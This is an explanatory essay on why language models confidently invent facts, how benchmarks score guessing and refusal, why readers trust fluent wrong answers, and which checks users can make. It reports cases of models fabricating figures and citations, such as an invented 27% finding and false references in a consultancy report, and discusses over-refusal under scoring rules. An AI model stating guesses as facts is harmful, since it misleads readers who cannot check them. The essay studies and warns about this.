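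Another worry is that penalties will make models decline too often. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 in 2025, placing fourth out of 36. The best indexes are now in the sixties, so it would be far behind the leaders. An explicit threshold also discourages needless refusals, since at t = 0.5 a model that declines a question it has an 80% chance of answering correctly gives up an expected 0.6 points.

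The hallucination rate has no such safeguard. If Fable 5.2 declined to answer another 10% of the questions, all of which it now gets right, its rate would fall from 57% to 39% (12/31), even though it would make the same number of errors. The rate should therefore always be reported alongside the model's accuracy.

The hardest objection is that a new score may not change how developers train their models. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on an ordinary test, but they don't measure how much such tests influence training. Developers can change how often a model guesses. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was roughly 80%, more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, and two of Google's newest models are now at 4%. The questions have changed, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop. Google may have been responding to the new score, or it may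 have had other reasons.

Artificial Analysis has also made the benchmark part of its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy counts for 10% of the total and the share of non-hallucinations (100% minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. This rewards declining, but it can also lower a model's total when the model answers more questions correctly. The two parts now contribute about 7.90 and 2.14 points to Fable 5.2's total. If the model correctly answered another 1% of the questions, which it now declines, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 60% (12/20). The contributions would become 8.00 and 2.00, so the total would fall slightly, while the Net Score would rise from 67 to 68.

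### Does the model decline the right questions?

A model that often declines to answer may turn down many questions it could have answered correctly, so its refusal rate doesn't measure how well it chooses which questions to decline. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill *knowledge-aware refusal* and proposes measuring it with the *Refusal Index*, the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting that question wrong. A model scores 1 if it is always more likely to decline whichever of two questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if it declines at random.

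Measuring it takes two rounds:

1. The model may answer or decline each question.
2. The researchers put the declined questions to the model again and require an answer.

Suppose a model declines 30 of 100 questions and gets 24 of those 30 wrong when it is required to answer them. It also gets 28 of the other 70 wrong, which makes 52 errors in all. If it had declined 30 questions at random, it would be expected to get only about 16 of them wrong. From these counts, a statistical model estimates that the correlation between declining a question and getting it wrong is about 0.57.

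Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. They also varied the instructions given to five open models to make the models more or less cautious. The number of refusals changed a great deal, but the Refusal Index hardly changed for any of the five except Gemma 3 12B. Telling a model to be cautious therefore seems to make it decline more often without making it much better at choosing which questions to decline.

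Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences between models in this skill, and the developer mattered more. The two Claude models had the highest scores, while the Gemini and GPT-4.1 models did worse than expected from their accuracy.

The models were also worse at declining the right questions when they had a text that didn't contain the answer. On questions about Wikipedia facts, five open models averaged 0.48 when they had no text to read, 0.32 when the test included texts that lacked the answer, and 0.24 when it included texts that contradicted themselves.

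The Refusal Index depends only on the order in which a model would decline questions, so a model with a perfect score could still answer far too many. It also ranked models less consistently across eight test settings than accuracy did, with an agreement of 0.47 against 0.87 (1 is perfect and chance gives 0.25). However, most of the agreement in the older combined scores came from accuracy or the number of refusals. With both influences removed, the Refusal Index had the highest agreement of the six measures, at 0.49, while the others ranged from 0.30 to 0.39.

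## Why readers do not notice fluent wrong answers

Readers can tell that a model has no answer to offer when it declines a question, but not when it guesses, because the guess looks like any other sentence. Someone who has never heard of Solveig Tarvik, the invented Norwegian botanist, can't check "14 April 1891, in Bergen" against memory. They can only judge it by how it reads, and it is well formed, exact and free of doubt.

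A natural explanation for why such answers pass as knowledge has three premises:

- Readers judge unfamiliar claims partly by how smoothly they read, how much detail they contain and how sure they sound.
- In human writing, these cues go with knowledge to some degree.
- A language model produces the same cues whether it tracks a fact or interpolates one.

If all of this is true, the cues no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, but readers go on using them. Bayes' rule shows how large the resulting mistake can be:

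odds after seeing an exact date = odds before × P(exact date | source knows) / P(exact date | source doesn't know).

Suppose that 80% of human writers who know a birthday state the exact day, and only 10% of those who don't know it make one up. An exact date then multiplies the odds that the writer knows by 8. A reader who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, ends at 2 to 1, or 67%. A model that always states an exact date multiplies the odds by 1, so the chance stays at 20%. Someone who reads the model's answer as if a person had written it will be 67% sure of answers that are right about one time in five. (These figures are made up.)

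### Does easy reading make a claim seem true?

In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against a white background. People judged the easier ones true more often than expected by chance and the harder ones true at about the chance rate, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Psychologists explain the result by *processing fluency*, the ease with which a person takes in information. People seem to treat that ease as a sign that the information is true.

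Coloured letters are very different from a chatbot's prose, and most people had little basis for judging these statements, so a small influence could change their answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came closer to the way people use chatbots in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people answers from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini) and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

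Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence ratings had an average AUROC of only 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation, where 0.5 is chance. Wording also had a strong effect on the ratings, which were lowest for answers that began with "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure", and highest for "I am sure".

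The evidence on friendliness is mixed. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which 477 people thought they were testing an AI health assistant. They found its false answers, one of which claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, likewise found that a warm tone made users agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers. According to Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024), Purdue University researchers found misinformation in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, but its polite and articulate style made people more likely to trust it.

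By contrast, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that politeness made users less likely to fall for errors. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) found that neither humanlike wording nor stated uncertainty significantly changed people's trust. Trusting a chatbot differs from believing one of its answers, so this result need not contradict Steyvers and colleagues' finding that "I am not sure" had a strong effect on readers. Still, the evidence that length and a confident tone make an answer more believable is better than the evidence that charm does.

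### Errors of the right kind

People can also miss an error about something they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson described this *semantic illusion* in 1981. It works because Moses and Noah are so similar. Both are Old Testament figures, and both of their stories involve water. Hardly anyone would miss the error if the question were about Richard Nixon.

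Interpolated errors tend to be the same kind of thing as the right answer, because the model fills a gap with what is typical. They are more like replacing Noah with Moses in the story of the ark than replacing him with Nixon. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got the author of *The Pianoplayers* wrong, it named another fiction writer. DeepSeek-V2-Lite confused Marie de' Medici with Marguerite of Valois, who had been married to the same French king. A reader who once knew the right name could easily miss the error. Erickson and Mattson's result makes this likely, though they tested questions written by people, not answers from language models.

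*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "semantic illusion" to the model's errors instead of the reader's. A wrong answer is a semantic illusion if some change to the question's wording, the instructions or the sampling settings gets the right one without adding any hints. If no such change works and the model never expresses doubt, the paper calls the answer a *confabulation*. In a semantic illusion, as with the Moses question, the knowledge is available but goes unused. The comparison is loose because people who fall for the Moses question overlook a mistake in what they read, while the model makes the mistake itself.

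The classification also depends on how many rewordings researchers try. Each extra rewording can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of answers the model can't reach. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the labels stabilized after about ten rewordings. A reader who sees only one reply can't tell the two kinds of error apart, because the model states both without any sign of doubt.

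### What confident writing is worth between people

The premise that people who write fluently, confidently and in detail tend to know their subject rests more on argument than on measurement. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

The cues have some value when the writer is a person. Inventing a birthday for a botanist takes some effort, and the inventor risks embarrassment if anyone checks. An honest biographer who doesn't have the date leaves it out or writes "around 1890". Editors catch some of the false dates that remain.

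But liars and bluffers produce the same cues on purpose, and many honest people are overconfident, particularly about hard questions. An exact date might multiply the odds by far more than 8 if it comes from an encyclopedia, but by hardly more than 1 if it comes from a stranger at a pub quiz. The argument holds as long as the association is strong enough for readers to have learned to rely on it.

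People seem to find it difficult to ignore the cues and judge an answer by what they know about its source. A user who did this might discount every chatbot answer about an obscure person, having heard that chatbots make things up. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which people took too little account of their advisers' characteristics. They gave too much weight to their own judgement and had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser in general to the case before them. They would accept that the adviser knew more on average, "but not in this particular case".

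That study is about people who make too little use of good advice, which is the opposite of believing something a chatbot made up. But difficulty applying general knowledge to a particular case could lead to either mistake. A reader may accept that chatbots often get birthdays wrong and still not doubt a chatbot that gives someone's birthday as 14 April 1891.

### The same wording for right and wrong answers

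GPT-5's descriptions of obscure rivers contained almost as many claims as its descriptions of famous ones, so the amount of detail did little to help readers tell which to trust. Kim and colleagues think that whether an answer sounds plausible is no longer a useful test, because current models are fluent by default and nearly every answer would pass.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's uncertainty gets through to readers. In a separate experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models normally gave and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, taken from token probabilities. The scores are AUROCs:

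| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The probabilities helped show which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of that information. Readers did beat chance, so the wording is not quite the same for right and wrong answers. Some of their small advantage may have come from what they already knew about the subject, in which case the wording helped them even less.

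Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This result is less reliable, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM2 got 50%. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have looked overconfident on these questions, however carefully they read. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because the models and the readers judged the same answers.

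Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed ratings of answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", keeping only those where the phrase matched the model's confidence. Among these, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, so it doesn't prove that a chatbot worded this way would work as well in daily use. But it suggests that people interpret expressions of doubt sensibly, and that the main fault is in the text they are given.

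The premise about language models therefore depends on how developers train them, which can change. Given the two models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, the fact that Gemini 4 Carbon answers a question at all multiplies the odds that it is right by about 25, compared with less than 2 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Hallucination detection software also has trouble with confident errors. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or preventing hallucinations and found that the detection methods flagged confident errors less often than replies in which the model expressed uncertainty. Readers need little help with those uncertain replies because the wording already warns them.

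### Six questions about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) put six questions to 3,132 people across five experiments. One asked the colour of the turtle in Enzo d'Alò's animated film *Momo*. They chose visual details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. Everyone could decline to answer. Some participants could also consult the model, and in the last experiment its answers appeared beside the questions automatically.

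In one experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without access to the model and 3% with it. In the other experiments, people without access declined 17% to 36% when no money was at stake, but access always brought the figure down to between 1% and 6%. Across the three larger experiments, again without money at stake, access to the model lowered the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In one of the three, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and access raised the average from 30 to 76.

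Results from the last experiment show where the extra errors came from. The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the right answers and the refusals that Marcoccia and colleagues report:

| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 27.1% | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Advice shown | 7.2% | 1.2% | 91.6% |
| No advice, money at stake | 27.1% | 39.3% | 33.6% |
| Advice shown, money at stake | 14.3% | 7.1% | 78.6% |

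Without money at stake, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 53 percentage points. About 33 of those points replaced refusals to answer and 20 replaced right answers, so most of the harm came from people answering questions they would otherwise have left unanswered.

The people who saw the advice seem to have copied nearly all of it. There were 18 stored answers, three for each question, and each participant saw one of the three. One of the 18 was acceptable (a green turtle), and another was partly right (white shirts with dark blue trim for the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham*, whose kit is white and red). The participants scored 7.2%, and someone who copied every answer would on average have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the shirts.

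The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, so these figures don't measure how chatbots affect people's accuracy in general. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were frequently right on the others. People who consulted one of those models might well have answered more accurately than people without help.

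The experiment suggests that the wrong answers contained little that made people doubt them. One stored answer even had Monica Bellucci playing the Italian driver, who is played by Paola Cortellesi. Marcoccia and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the design. They argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The experiment is weaker evidence for this, because the participants didn't know the advice was usually wrong. If chatbots have mostly given them right answers about films, following this one was reasonable.

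When the advice replaced right answers, it may not have overruled knowledge either. A turtle is probably green, and a cat is a good guess for the Egyptian woman's pet in another of the six questions. The researchers accepted both answers. Some people without advice may have been right because they interpolated well, in which case the model's stranger suggestions (a yellow turtle, a falcon) replaced good guesses with bad ones.

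Paying people for accuracy helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so anyone less than 50% sure would do better to decline. When advice was displayed, the incentive doubled the share of right answers and raised refusals from 1% to 7%. Under this rule, people with advice would still have lost an average of 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for people without it. In the two experiments where people chose whether to ask the model, they asked slightly less often when money was at stake (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one, 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other). So part of the problem is that people don't try very hard when nothing depends on the answer.

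The researchers never varied fluency, so their experiments don't show that it led people to accept the wrong answers. People might have accepted a curt list of the same answers just as readily. The researchers name three possible causes: people may trust AI, they may feel that having an answer on the screen makes it easier to commit to one, or the smooth wording may suppress the doubt that would otherwise make them pause.

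In their experiments on what they call "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI gave right or wrong answers, which avoids the problem of advice that is almost always wrong. In the experiment that Futurism singles out as the most striking, the 359 participants followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If we treat following the advice as high confidence and overruling it as low, the AUROC is about 0.56, close to what Steyvers and colleagues' readers managed. The participants could have worked out some of the answers themselves, since the tests included reasoning questions.

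### What expertise protects against

Doubting an answer does not help readers who lack the knowledge to correct it. In multiple-choice tests by Steyvers and colleagues, most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, which ranged up to professional exams. They gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time. The model was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have done better by keeping its answers.

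Experts should be better at noticing fluent wrong answers, and sometimes they are. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recalls asking Claude to summarise a paper on poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary reported that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the study had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth noticed at once because he had written the paper. He thinks nobody could have spotted the error from the summary alone, and observes that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

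General expertise in a subject helps a reader much less than knowing the particular fact in question. Experts know what is typical in their subject as well as many particular facts, and these two kinds of knowledge protect them against different errors. Knowing what is typical helps them notice answers that don't fit, such as a claim that a botanist who published in the 1920s was born in 1790. An interpolated answer usually does fit, because the model produced it from the same patterns that the expert has learned. A historian of botany would find nothing odd about a lichen specialist born in Bergen in 1891. Most computer scientists would accept the title that GPT-4o invented for Kalai's dissertation unless they remembered the real one or looked it up.

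Experts may even be at a disadvantage if an answer reassures them by fitting their field well. The semantic illusion also shows that people can know a fact and still not compare it with the text. Experts are best protected when they know the exact fact and have a reason to think about it, as an author does when reading a summary of his own paper.

Guesses are especially hard to notice in references. A citation has an author, a title, a publisher and a year, and a model can fill in each with something typical. The finished reference looks to a reader like evidence that someone has already checked the claim. Reviewers who read a bibliography only for completeness and format will not notice the guess, because the reference is complete and correctly formatted.

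In 2025 an Australian government department published a report on its welfare compliance system, for which it had agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000. The report cited works that don't exist and quoted a passage that was not in the court judgment it named. Neither the firm nor the department caught these errors before publication. According to the Associated Press, a University of Sydney welfare law academic spotted them afterward. He first noticed a book attributed to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field.

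Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. It didn't say that AI had caused the errors, but it disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o. The academic caught the false book because he knew the supposed author's work. If the reference had named an author he didn't know and a more plausible title, his expertise might not have helped, but searching a library catalogue would have.

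## Checks a user can make and how well each works

A search of a library catalogue would have exposed the false book in Deloitte's report within minutes, but checking every chatbot claim this way would take too long. Quicker checks need only the chat window. By Bayes' rule, passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong). If every right answer passes and nine in ten wrong ones do too, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1, while a failure shows that the answer is wrong. For most checks inside the chat window, a failure is likewise much stronger evidence than a pass. Researchers have rarely measured both rates for checks as ordinary users would do them, so much of the evidence is indirect.

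### Judge how rare the fact is

Before relying on an answer, a user can estimate how many web pages state the fact in question. This takes a few seconds and doesn't involve the chatbot. The user can consider whether the subject has a Wikipedia article in their language and whether that article would mention the detail. A model can learn a fact only if its training text reported it, so an answer about a fact that hardly any page states is probably a guess.

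The estimate gives you starting odds that an answer is right. GPT-5 mini got about 60% of PopQA's common facts right and 30% of its rare ones, so the odds are 3 to 2 for a common fact and 3 to 7 for a rare one. Every later check multiplies those odds, so the same result can be reassuring for a common fact and nearly worthless for a rare one.

It helps to do this claim by claim. The model's answer about the invented botanist Solveig Tarvik was "14 April 1891, in Bergen". The day is much less likely to be right than the country, Norway.

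Some facts about famous subjects are obscure, such as the rent Einstein paid as a student, and a name that every specialist knows may appear on very few pages. A guess can also be right, as "French" probably is for the notary from Lyon.

### Ask whether the thing exists

Before asking for details, a user can open a new conversation and ask whether there was a Norwegian botanist called Solveig Tarvik. "No" is an ordinary answer to that question, but not to "When was she born?", which assumes she existed. The small open models in the PHANTOMBENCH study made things up about invented names half as often when asked whether the names existed as when asked what the names meant.

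If you ask a model whether it knows of a person, a "no" or "I can't find her" is a good reason to stop and look elsewhere. It doesn't prove that she never existed, since some models withhold information about real people. A "yes" is much less useful. At best, it shows that the model recognises the name, not that it can give her birthday correctly, and the model may say "yes" only because the name sounds plausible. If you then ask for her birthday in the same conversation, the earlier "yes" is part of the model's input, which probably makes a refusal less likely.

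### Ask the same about someone you made up

A user can repeat the question with an invented name in place of the real one, after searching to check that nobody has that name. For example, the user could ask when and where Ragnfrid Tveitmark, a botanist who published on lichens in the 1920s, was born.

This check comes closest of all to the counterfactual test for tracking. Tveitmark is invented, so any birth date the model gives for her must come from the pattern of similar people. If it gives 2 June 1888 in Bergen, then it will produce an exact date and "Bergen" for a Norwegian botanist it has no information about. An exact date and "Bergen" for Tarvik are therefore no evidence that it has any information about her.

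If the model declines to answer about Tveitmark, that is not a good reason to trust what it wrote about Tarvik. The best evidence for this comes from a side experiment in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which used 350 short questions to compare invented artworks and papers with real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries by lesser-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The wording was the same for both. Models tended to decline when the item was invented and to guess when it was real and obscure.

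Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure subjects appear in the training text enough to encourage a guess but too little to make it correct. Jung and Gonen found that models that decline more often on invented names also decline more often on rare ones. These claims are compatible, because every model could still decline far more often on the invented names than on the rare ones. A model fails the check if it invents a life for Tveitmark, but if it declines, you have still learned little about how reliable it is on Tarvik.

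### Ask again in a fresh conversation

A user can paste the same question into a new chat, with any memory feature switched off, and compare the answers. A guessed birthday will usually change, as Kalai's did, while one the model has learned should stay the same.

The conversation has to be new because the model reads everything already in it, including its own mistakes. Fan and colleagues asked each model follow-up questions and found that 3–20% of the wrong references in its first reply reappeared in later replies. The error rate also rose from one reply to the next in the legal, research and medical conversations.

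In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors turned this check into a measurement called *semantic entropy*, which they described in *Nature*. It works as follows:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Sort the answers into groups that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a language model can make that judgement.
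3. Take the share p_c of the answers in each group c, and calculate H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

If ten answers all mean 14 March, H is 0, even if some say "14-03" and others "March 14". If seven give one date, two another and one a third, H is 0.80. Ten different dates give 2.30, the highest value possible with ten answers. Grouping answers by meaning is important because otherwise differences in wording would make a model appear uncertain even when it consistently gave the same date.

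Farquhar and co-authors designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and set aside errors that a model makes consistently. That exclusion has turned out to be a serious gap. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty separately for each part of an answer, describes how measures based on agreement show the least uncertainty when a model repeats the same false claim in every sample. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argues more generally that agreement between samples of one model is not independent evidence. Getting the same answer from one chatbot ten times is therefore weaker support than getting it from ten separate sources.

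How much is agreement worth, then? Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of your questions wrong. Suppose also that it repeats a wrong answer 68% of the time, about the rate for Mistral-7B's confident errors, and a right answer 95% of the time, which is an assumption. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Second answer agrees | Second answer differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 665 | 35 | 700 |
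| First answer wrong | 204 | 96 | 300 |
| Share of first answers wrong | 23% | 73% | 30% |

Agreement between the answers lowers the chance of an error only from 30% to about 23%, while disagreement raises it to about 73%. The check catches 96 of the 300 errors and wrongly flags 35 correct answers. When the answers disagree, you can't tell from the disagreement which one to believe, and both may be wrong.

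The chance that a matching answer is right also depends on how often the model gets that kind of question right. Agreement multiplies the odds of being right by 0.95/0.68, or about 1.4. On obscure questions that the model gets wrong 80% of the time, two matching answers still leave a 74% chance of error.

Asking in two or three conversations is probably enough, because the errors that survive a third attempt are increasingly ones that keep coming back. How much more repeats would help depends on how the average recurrence rate of 68% for wrong answers is spread across questions. If every wrong answer had an independent 68% chance of recurring each time, nine repeats that all agreed with the first answer would cut the chance of error to about 2%. If instead 68% of wrong answers recurred every time and the other 32% never did, with a similar all-or-nothing split for right answers, one repeat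 would expose every error that repetition can expose, and the chance of error would stay at 23% however many more times the user asked. Real models fall between these two extremes.

For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same everyday questions daily for ten weeks. Its team scored the replies to 22 questions by hand, covering simple facts as well as contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

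Asking a question again could easily fail to reveal some of the other faults that Full Fact describes. Chatbots presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. A model that has learned an old rule can give it each time it is asked. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which tests chatbots on questions about British public services, describes "high levels of inconsistency", while Full Fact found a handful of cases. The two projects used different questions and measures, so their results don't establish how often answers to everyday questions change.

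### Reword the question or turn it round

Asking the question again in different words is a stricter test than repeating it. A model that has learned the fact should give it however you ask, but a guess may depend on the wording.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google, November 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. It contains 544 elementary prompts in families of four closely related ones. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% of single prompts right, but they got all four prompts in a family right only 85.8% of the time on average.

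Much of that drop comes from requiring every answer to be right. A model that gets 97% of prompts right, with errors scattered at random, would get four in a row right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. Each of the five models got at least one prompt right in every family, so asking a variant of the question would often have revealed the error.

But Kelly and colleagues chose starting prompts that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image. Those models could do the task but made mistakes. If a model has no information about Tarvik, rephrasing the question won't help it find the right answer.

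The evidence for rewording is less encouraging when the question is about facts in text. The models Saynova and colleagues tested often gave the same answer about an invented person across many wordings, and rewording made no significant difference in the WikiProfile tests. Rewording can still catch some failures of recall, such as Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions. When you reword, you could leave out any clue that the model could be relying on. For example, you could ask about "S. Tarvik, who wrote on lichens in the 1920s" without mentioning Norway, and see whether the model still answers Bergen.

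Reversing the question is a harder test. In a fresh conversation, ask which botanist was born in Bergen on 14 April 1891. A guess works in one direction, from a name to a typical date. Nothing typical leads back from the date to Tarvik, so if the model names her unprompted, it very likely has a stored link between the two. (It may still have learned a false one.)

Few answers pass a reversed question, such as asking who was born on a given date, even when they are right. Models recall stored facts less well in the reverse direction, and a date of birth is rarely enough to identify anyone who isn't famous. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the answer is right, but a failure is only weak evidence that it is wrong, which is the opposite of most other checks. Asking "Was Tarvik born in Bergen?" is no substitute, because the question includes the answer.

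### Ask how sure it is

A user can ask the model to give the percentage chance that each part of its answer is right. These percentages can distinguish accurate answers from ones that only look accurate if they reflect how widely the model's probability is spread across possible answers, or some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar.

On PopQA's rare facts, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence seems to have fallen by only a little more than half as much as its accuracy. An answer given with 40% confidence is therefore worth checking, and so is one about an obscure person given with 90%. Comparing the figures for different parts of one answer is safer than taking any of them literally. If the model gives 95% for Norway and 30% for the day, Norway is probably the more reliable of the two.

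Asking a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" adds little. Some systems go further and have the model write questions about its own draft, answer them and revise. Huang points out that this self-verification still draws on the same knowledge as the draft. If a person's birthday was never in the training text, the model can't find it by checking its own answer.

### Do marked passages help readers catch errors?

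A chatbot could mark the doubtful parts of its answers without being asked. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this idea in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people who had degrees but didn't work in medicine. Each person got eight hard medical questions with answers written by GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants decided what the right answer was, and could open the links in the chatbot's reply or search Google in a panel beside it.

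A quarter of them saw the plain answer. The others saw one of three displays: a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading that darkened with the uncertainty of each word. The last column follows from how often people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers:

| Display | Final answers right | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
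| None | 65.7% | 48% |
| One score | 61.7% | 45% |
| Score for each step | 64.6% | 48% |
| Shaded words | 64.8% | 43% |

No display helped people catch more errors. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the displays may not have done harm either.

The displays did change how people behaved. People who saw shaded words agreed with the chatbot more often than those who saw none (73.0% against 67.4%). Those who saw a score for each step did less checking of their own. They opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page. If so, it replaced a check that could have exposed an error with one that depended on the model's estimate of its own reliability.

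The trial isn't a fair test of what a good display could do. The scores came from a small, older model, and such models are often confident when wrong, so better calibrated scores might have helped. The three displays also used different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the trial can't show whether shading words or scoring steps is better in itself.

*SpanUQ* warns that even then, readers who see a few highlighted phrases may infer that the system has checked the unmarked text. It has not, and the confident errors that a model repeats every time are the most likely to stay unmarked.

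### Ask for a source and open it

With web search switched on, a user can ask the model for a page that states the fact, open it, and find the sentence. Unlike the earlier checks, this one works whether or not the model was guessing, because the user relies on the page itself and would see if it gave a different date.

Asking is not enough, because a chatbot can fill in a reference in the same way as a birthday. The main experiment in *HalluHard* shows how often. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. Each model answered a question and two follow-ups. A program then sampled claims from the replies, fetched the cited source in full where it could, and checked both whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim. For programming, the program looked instead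 for packages and functions that don't exist, and counted a whole reply as wrong if it contained one. The table gives the error rates with and without web search:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
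| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by less than a third. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

These rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary chat. The questions are deliberately hard, both models date from late 2025, and even a true claim counts as an error if the cited source doesn't support it. The program's judgments of whether a source supported a claim also matched human readers' judgments only 88% of the time. The comparison between answers with and without search is more reliable because the same problems affect both.

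On the research questions, search eliminated most references that were wrong or didn't exist, but left many claims that the source didn't support. The rate of wrong or nonexistent references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The rate of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One reason so many unsupported claims remained may be that many papers are online mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

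A link to a real source is weak evidence that the sentence citing it is true. One false claim in the study cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of quiz questions, and said that the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says that the answers should not change over time. Somebody who checked only that the paper existed, or knew it by name, would have accepted the claim.

Checking a birthday against a biography page takes seconds, but checking claims about research papers takes longer. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to pick out and check just over 120 such claims, or about five minutes a claim.

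According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), a larger follow-up to a February 2025 BBC study found missing or misattributed sources in 72% of Gemini's answers about the news, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% of both Perplexity's and Copilot's. Given these differences, opening links probably matters more with some products than with others, though newer versions may do better.

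Huang notes that a search system can also pick the wrong person or thing at an intermediate step, and its later searches can then build a coherent answer about the wrong subject. Every link works and the sources support every sentence, but they describe a different Tarvik. A user can check that the page is about the right person before looking for the date.

### Use a source the chatbot didn't choose

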